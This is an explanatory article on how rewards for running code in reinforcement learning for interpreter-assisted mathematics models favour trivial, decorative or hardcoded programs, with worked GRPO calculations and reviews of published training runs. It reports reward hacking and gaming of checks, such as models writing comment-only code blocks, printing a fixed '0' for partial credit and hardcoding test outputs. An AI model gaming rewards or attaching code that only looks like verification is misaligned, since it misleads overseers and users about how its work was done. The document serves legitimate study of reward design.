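# Trivial and decorative code in mathematical reasoning with a code interpreter

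## What does it mean for code to play no part in a mathematical solution?

A language model that solves mathematics problems with a code interpreter alternates between reasoning in prose and writing short programs, usually in Python. The interpreter runs each program and returns the output, which the model can use as it continues. Bai, Min and colleagues (2025) call this code-integrated reasoning in *Towards Effective Code-Integrated Reasoning*. The more common term, tool-integrated reasoning, also covers other tools, such as search engines. Using an interpreter helps avoid the arithmetic slips that language models make.

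Some programs that a model writes contribute nothing to its solution. They contain only comments, print a fixed message, print an answer the model had already worked out in prose, or compute something the solution never uses. Such code runs without error and the final answer may well be correct, so checking for either will not detect it. A reader who sees a program followed by its output will naturally assume that the program produced the answer. Rewarding a model for running code relies on much the same assumption, and the mistake then affects the model's later behavior.

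### The loop of text, code and output

One example is the problem of counting the integers from 1 to 1000 that are divisible by exactly one of 3 and 5. There are 333 multiples of 3 and 200 multiples of 5. The 66 multiples of 15 are included in both counts and must be subtracted from each, so the answer is 333 + 200 − 2 × 66 = 401.

Li, Zou and Liu (2025), in *ToRL*, trained mathematics models of 1.5 and 7 billion parameters to use an interpreter, and their notation is convenient. A solution after k rounds is the sequence

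sₖ = r₁, c₁, o₁, …, rₖ, cₖ, oₖ

where each r is a stretch of reasoning in ordinary language, each c is a piece of code, and each o is what the interpreter returned for that code. The returned text, whether a result or an error message, is the observation. Writing M for the model, I for the interpreter, Q for the question and ⊕ for joining texts end to end, a round goes as follows:

- The model reads the question and everything so far, then writes more reasoning and a program: (rₖ, cₖ) = M(Q ⊕ sₖ₋₁).
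- The interpreter runs the program: oₖ = I(cₖ).
- The software appends all three to the record: sₖ = sₖ₋₁ ⊕ rₖ ⊕ cₖ ⊕ oₖ.

When the model writes the marker that closes a code block, the software pauses the model, runs the block, pastes in the observation and lets the model resume. This repeats until the model gives a final answer. The details vary by system. Li and colleagues allowed one program per solution by default, and when a program failed they passed back only the last line of the error message. The system in *Teaching Thinking Models to Reason with Tools* (2026) keeps variables and imports between programs, so later code can build on earlier code.

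After the observation oₖ arrives, the model writes the next stretch of text, and nothing in the loop requires that text to use it.

### From program-aided prompting to reinforcement learning

Earlier systems did not give the model this freedom. *Agentic Tool Use in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, traces this line of work to two prompting methods, PAL and Program of Thoughts. In *PAL* (Gao, Madaan and colleagues, 2022), the model saw a few worked examples and then wrote a program for a new question. Python ran the program once, after the model had finished, and the program's output was the answer. On GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems, this method solved 72.0% of the questions, against 65.6% when the same model reasoned step by step in prose. When Gao and colleagues put much larger numbers into the questions, PAL still solved about 61%, while prose reasoning fell to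 just over 20%.

Gao and colleagues tested whether the interpreter itself helped or whether writing Python was enough. When the model wrote the program and predicted its result without an interpreter, the solve rate fell from 72.0% to 23.2%, so most of the performance depended on running the code. In their design the model writes nothing after the program runs, so it cannot disregard the output, though it could still write a program that merely prints 401. They noted that one could instead run the program piece by piece and feed the results back to the model, but they used a single run. Later systems ran code in pieces, which made it possible for a solution to ignore what its code returned.

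Prompting relies on whatever skill a model already has. To improve that skill, developers train the model, often first with supervised training on example solutions, called a cold start, and then with reinforcement learning. For the cold start in *ReTool*, Feng, Huang and colleagues (2026) took written solutions to mathematics problems, replaced hand calculations with code and its output, and discarded the examples that ended in a wrong answer. On the 2024 AIME, an American high-school competition, their 32-billion-parameter model's score rose from 26.7% to 40.9% after the cold start, and to 67.0% after reinforcement learning. Li and colleagues used reinforcement learning without a cold start.

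In reinforcement learning, the model attempts each problem, a scoring rule gives each attempt a number, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring attempts more likely. A rollout is one complete attempt, including all its code and observations. Li and colleagues generated 16 rollouts per problem, and their algorithm compared each rollout with the others for the same problem.

An outcome reward depends only on the final answer. Both *ToRL* and *ReTool* give 1 for a correct answer and −1 for an incorrect one. An execution reward is a bonus or penalty based on whether the model wrote code or whether the code ran, regardless of what the code does. *ToRL* tested a 0.5 deduction for responses containing code that fails, but left it out of the main runs. *ReTool* used no execution reward, partly to limit reward hacking, where a model raises its score without doing what the score was supposed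 to measure.

Neither reward measures the code's contribution, which is the difference that the program and its output make to the correctness of the final answer.

### Six programs for one question

Suppose the model's prose has already arrived at 401, and the model now writes a program. The least it can write is a comment.

```python
# Count multiples of 3 and of 5, then remove the overlap
```

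Python skips comments, so running a code block that contains only comments returns nothing. The comments may describe a good plan, but they are still prose. Hong, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *DeepEyesV2*, gave an image-reasoning model a bonus for using code, and the model ended up writing one block per question, typically filled with placeholder comments.

```python
print("checking")
```

The line `print("checking")` outputs only a word that was already in the program before it ran. This line and a bare comment are both trivial code, since they run but compute nothing relevant. Searching for print statements would flag useful programs as well as trivial ones, because the prompt in *R1-Code-Interpreter* (2025) requires every program to deliver its output with `print`.

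```python
answer = 401
print(answer)
```

In a hardcoded answer, the program only prints a number that the prose supplied. The output is relevant and correct, and the solution may quote it, but if the prose had reached a wrong number, the program would have printed that instead. *CodeSteer* (Chen, Hao and colleagues, 2025) reports that general-purpose models frequently produce "text-like" code of this kind when prompted to solve puzzles and other symbolic tasks. In robot planning, *Code-as-Symbolic-Planner* (2025) describes programs that just print the plan as text, and calls them trivial. A hardcoded answer differs from `print("checking")` because its output looks exactly like the output of a program that solved the problem.

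```python
print(sum(range(1, 1001)))
```

Here the interpreter adds the integers from 1 to 1000 and returns 500500, which plays no part in the solution. Code is decorative when it runs without errors, and may compute something real, but the solution does not use its output. The label depends on how the code relates to the text around it, since the same line would be the whole solution to a problem asking for the sum of the first thousand integers. Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025) had already applied the word to plain-text reasoning in *Can Aha Moments Be Fake?*, where a step is decorative when it makes minimal causal contribution to the model's answer.

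Decorative code can be relevant to a problem, and even solve it, without contributing to the model's answer. *When to Trust Tools?* (Xu, Ji and colleagues, 2026) describes a mathematics model asked for the squared distance from the origin to the nearest point of the curve y = x²/2 − 9. The model reached 18 in its prose, and its program returned the correct value, 17, but the model still answered 18. Xu and colleagues tested four mathematics models on four sets of problems and found that ignored correct outputs like this one accounted for at least 15% of the errors in every combination.

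```python
print(333 + 200 - 2*66)
```

Here, execution adds a little arithmetic. If the prose had stopped at the formula, the interpreter would do the final calculation and rule out a slip in it. But the reasoning that matters, that the overlap must be subtracted twice, took place in the text. A model that forgot to double the 66 would write `print(333 + 200 - 66)` and get 467, the number of integers divisible by at least one of 3 and 5, and nothing in the output would look wrong.

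Chen and colleagues give an example in which the same division of labour fails. They asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to combine 3, 5, 8 and 13 into 24. Under one prompt, the model wrote a program that searched through orderings and operations and found a solution. Under another, the model said in prose that it had tested various combinations and found (3 × 8) − (13 − 5), then wrote a program that only evaluated that expression, which equals 16. The hard part was the search, which the model had left to the prose.

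```python
count = 0
for n in range(1, 1001):
    if (n % 3 == 0) != (n % 5 == 0):
        count += 1
print(count)
```

The loop tests every integer and returns 401 without using the formula. If the prose had not yet reached an answer, this program would solve the problem. Because the prose already has 401, the program is confirming code, which uses a real calculation to recompute a result already reached in the text. Unlike the hardcoded answer, the loop's result could have differed from the prose, because the loop would still have returned 401 if the prose had given 467.

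Code written to check an answer sometimes contradicts it. In one of Li and colleagues' examples, a question about balls numbered 1 to 12, the model's prose arrived at 2, 10 and 13. The program it wrote as a check returned 3, 10 and 12, and the model changed its answer to match. Code meant only as a check can therefore contribute to the solution, which is one reason its value in training data is open to dispute.

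### Why the boundary is a matter of degree

Some programs are hard to classify as either contributing to a solution or not. The one-line sum, for example, performs a real and relevant calculation, but most readers could do it in their heads.

In *AIMO-2 Winning Solution*, Moshkov, Hanley and colleagues (2025) found that the code in solutions for a mathematics training set was often irrelevant or only rechecked earlier steps. To sort the solutions, they had a language model grade each program as trivial, moderate or significant, according to how hard the same work would be by hand. Solving 3x² − 5x + 2 = 0 is trivial on this scale, solving four linear equations in four unknowns is moderate, and trying all 3.6 million routes through eleven cities is significant. Their "trivial" category is broader than trivial code in the sense above because it includes easy but genuine calculations. `print(333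 + 200 - 2*66)` would presumably fall under it. The counting loop is harder to classify, because checking a thousand integers by hand is tedious, but nobody who knows the formula would need to.

Moshkov and colleagues also had the grader separate novel calculations from verification. A program counts as verification if its result already appears in the preceding text. In one of their examples, the prose gives the remainder of 7⁹⁹⁹ divided by 1000 as 143, and the program then computes it, with the comment "Should print 143". The rule is sensible, but it classes both the hardcoded 401 and the full recount as verification, although only the recount could have exposed an error.

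The size of a calculation also doesn't determine whether the solution uses it. Another program in the same grading instructions looks for non-negative integer solutions of 17x + 23y = 3284, and the interpreter returns eight pairs. The text that follows gives the solution as x = 11, y = 1, which is not among the eight and does not satisfy the equation. The program is still graded moderate because the scale measures the work done by the code, not whether the solution uses the result.

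Code can also contribute to a solution to varying degrees. Zhao and colleagues score each step of a written argument on a continuous scale of causal influence and treat scores of 0.005 or less as decorative. Any such cut-off is a choice, as it would be for programs, but the clear cases lie far from it. *Understanding Tool-Integrated Reasoning* (2025) describes three ways in which code contributes substantially. It can run a genuine algorithm on a problem reformulated in prose, test conjectures while the route to a solution is still unclear, or carry out calculations too intricate to do reliably in prose.

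All six programs for the divisibility question run without error. If the final answer is 401, a scoring rule that combines correctness with clean execution gives the bare comment the same score as the counting loop.

Even among ordinary programs, running without error is a weak sign of a good solution. Bai and colleagues examined 960 responses to problems from the 2024 and 2025 AIME, written by a mathematics model they had trained with an interpreter. All the code ran without error in 60.6% of the 345 correct responses and 36.0% of the 615 incorrect ones. Correct responses were more likely to have error-free code, but there were so many more incorrect responses that slightly more than half of those with error-free code gave the wrong answer.

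## Why does rewarding code that runs favour code that does nothing?

With an outcome reward alone, empty code doesn't affect the score, so training neither encourages nor discourages it. Adding a reward for code that runs favours code that does nothing, because such code almost never fails.

Suppose that a correct answer scores 1, a wrong answer scores −1, and a crash deducts another 0.5. Call a program serious if it attempts part of the problem, and let c be the share of a model's serious programs that crash. Compared with `print("checking")`, a serious program loses 0.5 × c on average through crashes. If it raises the chance of a correct answer by g, it gains 2g, because right and wrong answers are 2 points apart. Serious code therefore scores higher only when g exceeds c/4. If 40% of a model's serious programs crash, they would have to raise accuracy by more than ten percentage points.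 Without the deduction for crashes, any improvement in accuracy would be enough.

The threshold is highest for a model that still programs badly, which is also the model with the most to gain from practice.

### Three ways to reward execution

The simplest execution reward is a penalty for failed code. *APOLLO* (2022), a system for numerical reasoning, gave −2 for a program that would not run, −1 for one that ran but produced a wrong answer, and +1 for a right one. The program was the whole response, so the model had to write one. In code-integrated reasoning, the model can avoid the penalty by writing no code. Very simple code is nearly as safe, and Li and colleagues raised the possibility that the 0.5 deduction they tested in *ToRL* could encourage it. In *CoRT* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2025), the penalty applies only when every program in a response fails, so one working line of code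 is enough to avoid it.

Training can teach a model to avoid tools altogether, as happened with *S1-VL* (2026), an image-reasoning model. Its tool score at first gave full marks to a rollout with no tool calls, and the model stopped calling tools. The revised score gave 0 for no calls and full marks for a single call, and a separate bonus was added for making at least one call. This removed the reward for avoiding tools, but as described, the new rule would also give full marks to a single call that does nothing.

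The second form is a bonus for any successful call, whether or not the answer is right. *Tool-R1* (Zhang, Zeng et al., 2025) trained models to operate web browsers, file readers and other tools by writing Python. A judge model scores each answer 1 if it is correct, 0.5 if partially correct and 0 if wrong. The reward adds 0.3 times the share of the rollout's code blocks that parse, plus 0.3 times the share of the parsed blocks that run without error. Because both terms are proportions, one empty block gets the full 0.6, and further blocks can lower that bonus but not raise it. A wrong answer with a single `print("checking")` therefore scores 0.6, more than the 0.5 for a partially correct answer alone.

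A more detailed bonus may still reward code that does nothing. *ARCHER* (Dixit, Patel and colleagues, 2026) trains small mathematics models to use a calculator. On problems whose reference solution needs the calculator, the tool reward depends on whether the model makes a call, whether an observation accompanies it, and whether the two agree with what the calculator actually computes. Entering just the number 401 would seem to satisfy all three conditions.

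Unconditional bonuses can also produce far too many tool calls. *OpenReward* (2025) describes a model that uses tools to judge long answers. The model originally received its tool reward only when its judgment was correct, and removing that condition led it to search excessively.

That result is a good reason to use the third form, a bonus given only when the final answer is correct. *What Does Vision Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Really Learn?* (2026) tested such a bonus on image models that can crop and enlarge a picture, adding 0.1 to the reward when a response was correct and called the tool. In *CodeDance*, Song, Li and colleagues (2025) describe another, used in the image-reasoning system DeepEyes, which rewards successful tool executions when the answer is correct.

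Under this rule, empty code attached to a wrong answer earns nothing. But the condition applies only to the answer, which can come entirely from the prose. A model that has already worked out that the answer is 401 can still get the bonus by adding an empty call or a program that prints 401.

### From rewards to advantages

A bonus of 0.1 looks too small to matter beside a reward of 1 for being right. Whether it matters depends on how the training algorithm turns rewards into updates. Many of these systems use group-relative policy optimisation, or GRPO, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced as a cheaper alternative to training a second model to estimate how good a response is. Within the group of rollouts for one problem, the group-relative advantage of rollout i is

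Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − μ) / σ

where Rᵢ is its reward, μ is the mean reward of the group, and σ is the group's standard deviation, the square root of the average squared distance from μ. A positive advantage makes the rollout more likely in future and a negative one makes it less likely. The algorithm applies the same advantage to everything the model wrote in that rollout, so the prose and the code rise or fall together.

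On a hard problem, all eight rollouts might be wrong, four with serious code that crashes and four with a trivial print. With the penalty from *ToRL*, the crashed attempts score −1.5 and the trivial ones −1. The mean is −1.25 and every reward is 0.25 from it, so the standard deviation is 0.25. The trivial prints get an advantage of (−1 + 1.25)/0.25 = +1, and the crashed attempts get −1.

With an outcome reward alone, all eight rollouts would have scored −1 and the model would have learned nothing from the problem. With the penalty added, it learns to write trivial prints and to reproduce the wrong reasoning around them, since the advantage covers the whole rollout. Rollouts with no code would have scored the same as those with trivial prints, because the penalty treats both alike.

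The problem is less severe when serious code sometimes succeeds. Suppose two rollouts reach the correct answer with working code, two crash and give wrong answers, and four use trivial prints and give wrong answers. The mean reward is −0.625 and σ is about 0.96.

| Rollouts | Reward | Advantage | Advantage without the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 correct, working code | +1 | +1.69 | +1.73 |
| 2 wrong, crashed code | −1.5 | −0.91 | −0.58 |
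| 4 wrong, trivial print | −1 | −0.39 | −0.58 |

Serious code still has the higher average advantage here, at +0.39 across its four rollouts against −0.39 for the trivial prints. Without the penalty, the averages would have been +0.58 and −0.58, so the penalty removes about a third of the gap. It also gives a failed attempt at programming a much lower advantage than no attempt, although both end in a wrong answer.

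If all eight rollouts on an easy problem are correct, and the two that make a call each earn an extra 0.1, those two score 1.1 and the other six score 1. The mean is 1.025 and σ is only 0.043. The two with a call therefore get (1.1 − 1.025)/0.043, or about +1.73, and the other six get about −0.58.

An outcome reward gives these same advantages when two rollouts are right and six are wrong. Training therefore pushes the model towards making a call as strongly as it would otherwise push it towards solving the problem, and it makes six correct solutions less likely. A smaller bonus would not help, because σ would shrink in the same proportion.

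Gwak and Ritter (2026), in *Self-Improvement with Auxiliary Rewards*, derived this cancellation for a small mathematics model that worked without code. They wanted to prefer some responses over others when all gave the same answer, so they added an adjustment of at most 0.05, based on the model's own token probabilities. That is far too small to lift a response that disagrees with the majority above one that agrees. Yet in a unanimous group, with λ as the coefficient on the adjustment bᵢ, the advantage becomes

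Aᵢ = (bᵢ − b̄) / (s + ε/λ)

where b̄ and s are the mean and standard deviation of the adjustments, and ε is a constant of one millionth that prevents division by zero. The coefficient survives only in the last term. For a call bonus like the one in the example, λ would have to fall to about two millionths before the advantages halved. In a mixed group the coefficient does not cancel, because differences in the answers also contribute to the standard deviation. There a small bonus stays small.

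### How often the execution reward decides alone

The answers in a group are often all correct or all incorrect. If a model solves a problem with probability p, this happens in a group of eight with probability p⁸ + (1 − p)⁸, which is under 1% when p is 0.5 but 43% when p is 0.9. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) applied the formula to the recorded solve rates of 215,608 mathematics problems and found that 44% of groups of eight would be all correct or all incorrect.

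If every rollout in a group earns the same outcome reward, the group has no effect on the model when that is the only reward. With an execution reward added, the group produces an update if some of its rollouts ran code and others didn't, and execution alone determines the direction of that update. Some training software discards groups whose rewards have a standard deviation of zero, a technique from DAPO. If the software computes the standard deviation from the total reward, the execution reward keeps groups that differ in execution in the training data.

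The updates continue until every rollout receives the bonus. The rewards in a unanimous group are then equal again, so such a group would not move the model from empty calls towards useful ones.

Requiring a correct answer for the bonus removes its effect on groups where every answer is wrong, because none of their rollouts can earn it, but not on groups where every answer is right. The remaining pressure to call the interpreter therefore falls most heavily on problems the model already solves reliably, where code can help least. The crop-and-zoom experiments fit this pattern. The 0.1 bonus led to more calls that corrected a wrong answer, but also to more that produced a wrong answer where the model would have been right without the tool.

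The best data on conditional bonuses come from rewards for short responses. In *CONCUR*, Leng, Si and colleagues (2026) trained language models on mathematics, programming, instruction following and writing. Wrong mathematics answers earned no length reward. Their baseline algorithm standardises each kind of reward separately and adds the results. In one of their worked examples, all eight responses are correct, but one has a length reward 0.01 lower than the rest. That response gets a combined score of −2.47, lower than the −1.87 for a wrong response in a group split evenly between right and wrong.

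In a training run with a 4-billion-parameter model, every response was correct in 16% of the mathematics groups used for the last 20 updates. Removing the conditional rewards raised the mathematics score by 7.9 points and lowered the writing score by 5.3. The comparison removed these rewards from all four tasks at once, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the all-correct groups, but it shows that a bonus may do considerable damage even when only correct answers can earn it in full.

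### What changes without the division

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, proposed dropping the division by σ for a different reason. They pointed out that dividing by σ gives extra weight to problems the model nearly always gets right or nearly always gets wrong, where σ is small. In their version, called Dr. GRPO, the advantage is just the reward minus the group's mean reward.

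For the easy problem above, the advantages then shrink from +1.73 and −0.58 to +0.075 and −0.025. In the mixed group, a correct rollout gets +1.625. The call bonus now counts for less than a twentieth of what a correct answer does, which is roughly what one would expect from a bonus of 0.1. On the hard problem, the trivial prints get +0.25 and the crashed attempts −0.25, which is still substantial because the penalty of 0.5 is not small.

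*Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) compared the two calculations on tasks with graded rather than right-or-wrong rewards. In its example, one group has rewards of 0, 0.5 and 1, and another has rewards of 0.45, 0.5 and 0.55. After division, both groups have the same advantages, although the second is close to a tie. Without the division, rewards rose faster in training and peaked higher. The test involved no code interpreter, so it supports the general point about small differences but does not show how much trivial code removing the division would prevent.

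The direction of the update stays the same, however. When every answer is right, only the rollout with the call has a positive advantage, and when every answer is wrong, the rollout with the trivial print still scores higher than the one that crashes. Small updates repeated over thousands of groups may still make trivial code more common, but more slowly.

### Why matching the output to the answer rewards hardcoding

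An obvious fix is to reward code only if its output equals the model's final answer. For the divisibility problem, this would reject the bare comment, the program that prints "checking", and the irrelevant sum of 500500. It would also encourage the model to use the program's output. In the example where the program returned 17 and the model answered 18, the model would have earned the reward by answering 17.

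But `print(401)` passes too, and more reliably than anything else, because the model copied the number from its prose. The counting loop can fail through a bug, or return a list when the answer is a number. A program that finds the 66 multiples of 15 and leaves the last step to the text can be essential to the solution, but its output would not match the answer. The only program that always passes is the one that computes nothing, so training a model solely on this reward favours it.

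Amonkar, Mohan and colleagues (2026), in *Solver-Like Behavior in Large Language Models as Formalizers*, measured how well checking a program's output against the model's earlier reasoning separates hardcoded programs from those that compute an answer. They asked three reasoning models to write programs for scheduling, planning and logic puzzles, and compared each program with the preceding reasoning. Of the 45 hardcoded programs they could compare, 44 printed exactly the answer in the reasoning, compared with 88% of the 1,174 programs that searched for a solution independently. A reward for matching would therefore have gone to a larger share of the hardcoded programs. The gap might be narrower in code-integrated reasoning, where a model can still revise its answer after it sees the output.

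Adding a correctness condition does not separate them either. All 26 hardcoded programs that copied a correct answer passed the puzzle's own checker. The same weakness affects rewards that score a program's output directly. *PEARL* (2026), which trains models to turn written descriptions into optimisation problems, bases its main reward on the objective value the executed program returns. As described, that rule would also reward a program that printed the right value as a constant.

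When the reasoning was wrong, none of the 19 hardcoded programs gave a correct answer, while 32% of the 84 independent programs did. Hardcoding was rare in these models. Only 47 of the 1,791 programs that ran were hardcoded, and 40 of those 47 came from one model on one set of problems. But Amonkar and colleagues only prompted the models and did not reward them for matching. With such a reward, training would start to reinforce hardcoded programs even if only a few appeared in a group.

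## What happened in training runs that rewarded running code?

The reward rules show which behaviour training favours, but a model may never try the behaviour that would earn the most reward, or the run may end before that behaviour spreads. In published runs on mathematics, one penalty for failing code did not improve accuracy, but a milder one did. An image-reasoning model given a bonus for code ended up writing comments, and a programming model given partial credit for code that ran without errors learned to print "0". No published run on text-only mathematics appears to show a model collecting an execution reward with a print statement or a hardcoded answer.

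### Code use when only the answer counts

Mathematics models often write more code as training goes on even when the reward ignores it, so a rise in code use says little about an execution reward. In the main runs of *ToRL*, Li and colleagues rewarded only the final answer. The code ratio, which is the share of responses that contain code, still rose from 40% to 80% within the first 100 training steps. They tracked three other measures:

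- The pass ratio is the share of executed programs that run without error. It was higher among correct responses than among incorrect ones.
- The executed code ratio is the share of the model's programs that the interpreter ran at all. The main runs allowed one program per solution, so the software ignored any further ones.
- The last measure is the share of code that the model wrote before giving its final answer, as opposed to code it added afterwards as a check.

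All three rose during training, and Li and colleagues concluded that the model had learned to write less ineffective code.

But none of these measures depends on what a program computes. A response raises the code ratio, the pass ratio and the share of code written before the answer even if it only runs `print("checking")` or prints a hardcoded 401 before stating its answer. The executed code ratio can rise just because the model stops writing second programs that the interpreter would not have run.

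Models trained with an interpreter scored higher than models trained without one. The 7-billion-parameter *ToRL* model scored 43.3% on the 2024 AIME, about 14 percentage points (roughly four of the 30 problems) more than a model trained without the tool. *Agent RL Scaling Law* (2025) also reports a gain for a general-purpose 7-billion-parameter model that, like ToRL, was rewarded only for correct answers. It averaged 31.0% over seven sets of problems, against 22.7% for a version trained without code. Its code use fell at first, probably because its early programs were poor, and then rose. These gains show that access to an interpreter helped on average, but not which programs helped or how many did nothing.

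The example solutions in a cold start can also teach a model to make calls that add little. In *Learning to Use Tools*, Xu and Wang (2026) trained a model with a calculator on Countdown, a puzzle about combining given numbers to reach a target. They added a confirming calculator call to example solutions that were already correct. Reinforcement learning that rewarded the final answer then raised first-attempt accuracy from 35.8% to 66.0% in their best run. Under matched training with another algorithm, accuracy was 56.6% with the calculator and 50.6% without it, so the tool helped even though the model had started from examples full of confirming calls.

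Tool use can also disappear for reasons unrelated to whether it is rewarded. When Xu and Wang trained with GRPO, reward and calculator use both collapsed after about 30 steps. They attributed this to noisy updates from groups in which nearly all rollouts scored the same.

A model trained with an outcome reward can still make plainly needless tool calls. In *Spurious Tool Use*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a model on 500 factual questions, where web search helps, and 500 mathematics problems, where Python does. They attached an irrelevant tag, such as a label resembling an entry in a web index, to every factual question. When they added that tag to grade-school mathematics problems after training, the model's search rate rose from 0.9% to 40.1%, while its accuracy changed little, from 84.4% to 83.0%.

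The reward did not depend on searching, but the model had learned to associate the tag with the search tool, and a useless search rarely made its answer wrong. When Yang and colleagues instead attached tags that suggested code to the mathematics problems, the model did not start running Python needlessly on factual questions. They think this is because it had made little progress on the mathematics.

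### Penalties for code that fails

Li and colleagues added the 0.5 deduction in *ToRL* because successful execution and correct answers tended to go together. This correlation is weak grounds for a penalty, because a hard problem makes a model more likely both to write a program that crashes and to answer wrongly. The two can go together even if fixing the crash would not correct the answer.

They tested the penalty only on their 1.5-billion-parameter model, and it did not improve performance. In the same set of experiments, allowing two programs per solution instead of one raised average accuracy by about 2 points, so at least some changes were detectable. They hypothesized that the penalty didn't help because it encourages overly simple code, but the comparison they plotted was of performance, not of the programs. Another explanation fits the result equally well. The pass ratio was already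 rising in the runs without a penalty, so adding one may have made little difference.

A gentler penalty did better in *CoRT*, the work of a different team. There, Li and colleagues trained two versions of a 1.5-billion-parameter mathematics model, which had learned from different example solutions in the cold start. Each response could run up to 15 programs, and the reward was

R = Rₐ + ωR_c

where Rₐ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, R_c is −1 if every program in the response fails and 0 otherwise, and ω sets the weight of the penalty. The purpose was to stop the model from getting stuck in a loop of failing programs.

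With ω at 0.1, the first version peaked at 43.1% on the 2024 AIME, compared with 37.9% without the penalty. The second peaked at 41.0%, compared with 38.3%. Each score averages 16 attempts at 30 problems, so the gains are about 25 and 13 extra correct attempts out of 480. These are peak scores from the training curves, so they overstate every run's performance. Still, both versions scored higher with the penalty, and the first stayed ahead for most of training. This is the best published evidence that a small execution reward can help a mathematics model.

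The evidence that a large penalty hurts is weaker. With the penalty weight ω at 0.5, accuracy jumped to 41.4% at step 60 and then fell sharply. *CoRT* concludes that a strong penalty discourages a model from experimenting with code. But that run began from a different supervised model, so the penalty weight was not the only change. *Teaching Language Models to Reason with Tools* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2025) reports the same figures, but it is a later version of *CoRT* and should not count as a second experiment.

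The two penalties have similar names but different rules, which may explain why only one helped. In *ToRL*, the model could use one program per solution, and a crash lowered the reward by a quarter of the gap between a right answer and a wrong one. In *CoRT*, a response was penalized only if all its code failed, and the penalty was a tenth of the gap, or half of it at ω = 0.5.

Three weights tested on different models with different cold starts can't establish a trend, even though a tenth helped, a quarter made no difference and a half did harm. The weight also matters less than it seems, because GRPO cancels it in groups where every answer is wrong. *CoRT* trained on problems that the model had solved once in eight attempts, and at that rate about a third of groups of eight contain no correct answer.

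The penalty in *CoRT* also applied rarely. In the first version, about 78% of programs ran without error, and the average response came to contain between two and three programs. If failures were independent, every program would fail in about 5% of responses with two programs and about 1% of those with three. The true rate was probably higher, because a model that misunderstands an error tends to repeat it. Still, most responses were unlikely to be penalized, so the model had little reason to simplify its code. The gain may have come from fewer loops of repeated errors, as the team intended, rather than from the model learning that running code is good in general.

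*Agentic Reasoning and Tool Integration for LLMs via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a much stronger incentive to run code in mathematics. A correct answer earns a reward of 2, and the model can earn up to 1 more depending on the share of its programs that run successfully, whether or not the answer is right. As in *Tool-R1*, a single empty program can earn the full bonus. The paper presents two solutions in which the trained model closely combines code and reasoning, but these selected examples don't show how often it wrote more trivial code.

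### Bonuses and partial credit in other tasks

The most direct observation of empty code comes from the pilot experiments for *DeepEyesV2*. Hong and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL, a model that reads images and text, using reinforcement learning without a cold start.

The first experiment had no bonus for code. The model occasionally wrote Python early on, but its programs were often buggy or failed to run. It gradually stopped writing code and instead reasoned briefly before answering. The opposite happened in *ToRL*, where the starting model specialised in mathematics and already used code in 40% of its responses. Code that rarely runs cannot improve accuracy much, so an outcome reward does little to reinforce it.

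Hong and colleagues then added a bonus for using code, taken from an earlier system, DeepEyes. At first the model produced correct, runnable programs, as intended. As training continued, it converged on exactly one code block per question, which typically held placeholder comments. Song and colleagues also saw comment-only code in their image-reasoning model when they rewarded every successful call.

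The bonus for running code looked like a success early in training, and the empty code appeared later. A run that stopped early, or a chart that covered only the first part of training, would have shown a model learning to program.

The fall to one code block per question was not a warning sign in itself. In *Agent RL Scaling Law*, more than 90% of the correct responses that used code ran exactly one program, even without a bonus for running code. Hong and colleagues could tell decorative code from useful code only by reading it.

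They say only that the comments "typically" appeared, without giving a frequency, and do not report how accuracy changed. It is also unclear whether they kept DeepEyes's condition that only correct answers earn the bonus. If they did, comment-only code took over even though wrong answers earned no bonus.

The larger uncertainty is how the bonus would have affected a model that could already program, because Hong and colleagues dropped the bonus when they added a cold start. They first trained the model for their final system on example solutions with correct answers and error-free code, then used reinforcement learning with rewards for accuracy and format only. The *CoRT* models also had a cold start, which may partly explain why their execution penalty was harmless.

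Rewarding code may also cause problems if a model calls it too often. *AIR* (2026) describes models trained with a code reward on mathematics problems that include images. When such a model made too many calls for too long, its output grew steadily more random and training eventually collapsed. This setting is closer to text-only mathematics than that of *DeepEyesV2*, but the problem was the number of calls, and the finding doesn't show whether the programs were empty.

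The clearest case in programming is an experiment on partial credit. In *Agnostics*, Boruch-Gruszecki, Zi and colleagues (2025) trained a 4-billion-parameter model to solve competition problems in Lua, a scripting language much rarer than Python in training data. Their normal reward was 1 for a program that produced the right output on every test and 0 otherwise. Two further runs also gave 0.2 to a program that printed the wrong output but ended without an error.

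The average partial credit rose faster than the average full credit. The responses that Boruch-Gruszecki and colleagues inspected often labeled the answer a "draft" and then gave a program that ignored the problem, such as one that printed a fixed "0". They also tried rewarding programs that passed only the public tests, which are visible to the model. That encouraged a different kind of hardcoding, in which the program contained the expected outputs for those tests.

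The two runs with partial credit scored lower on both benchmarks, counting only programs that passed every test. On held-out problems like those in training, they scored 13.3% and 15.6%, against 24.8% with the normal reward. On the other benchmark, they scored 18.6% and 20.2%, against 23.0%. This second gap is weaker evidence, because two repeat runs with the normal reward scored 19.9% and 21.6% there, so one of the partial-credit runs beat one of the repeats. The drop on the first benchmark is much larger, and the inspected programs suggest why.

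In *Agnostics*, the program is the answer, so a model that prints "0" earns 0.2 points but gives up almost any chance of the full point. The model drifted toward printing "0" anyway. This result is more worrying for code-integrated mathematics, where a model can put its answer in the prose and attach a useless program without affecting correctness, so it loses even less reward by writing trivial code.

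Another difference, however, gives empty code less of an advantage in mathematics. Before training, the model solved only 11% of the Lua problems on the second benchmark, compared with 34% in Python. Mathematics models usually write Python, and their programs tend to be short, so fewer of them should crash.

### What mathematics runs have recorded

The mathematics runs show how accuracy changed, how often the models wrote code and how often that code ran, but researchers have inferred the rest. *ToRL* hypothesizes that its penalty failed to help because it may have led the model to write overly simple programs. The evidence that a bonus would lead a mathematics model to write comments comes from an image model trained without a cold start, and the evidence for fixed print statements comes from a programming model working in an unfamiliar language. Both inferences are reasonable, since the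 same incentive is present in mathematics. But the strength of that incentive depends on how well the model already programs, and the mathematics models start out better at programming.

The lack of a recorded case is not very reassuring, because the measures these papers usually plot might not distinguish such a case from mastery of the interpreter. Suppose a mathematics model did what Qwen2.5-VL did and attached one block of comments to every solution. Its code ratio and pass ratio would both be 100%, and if it was already good at reasoning in prose, its accuracy might hold steady or keep rising.

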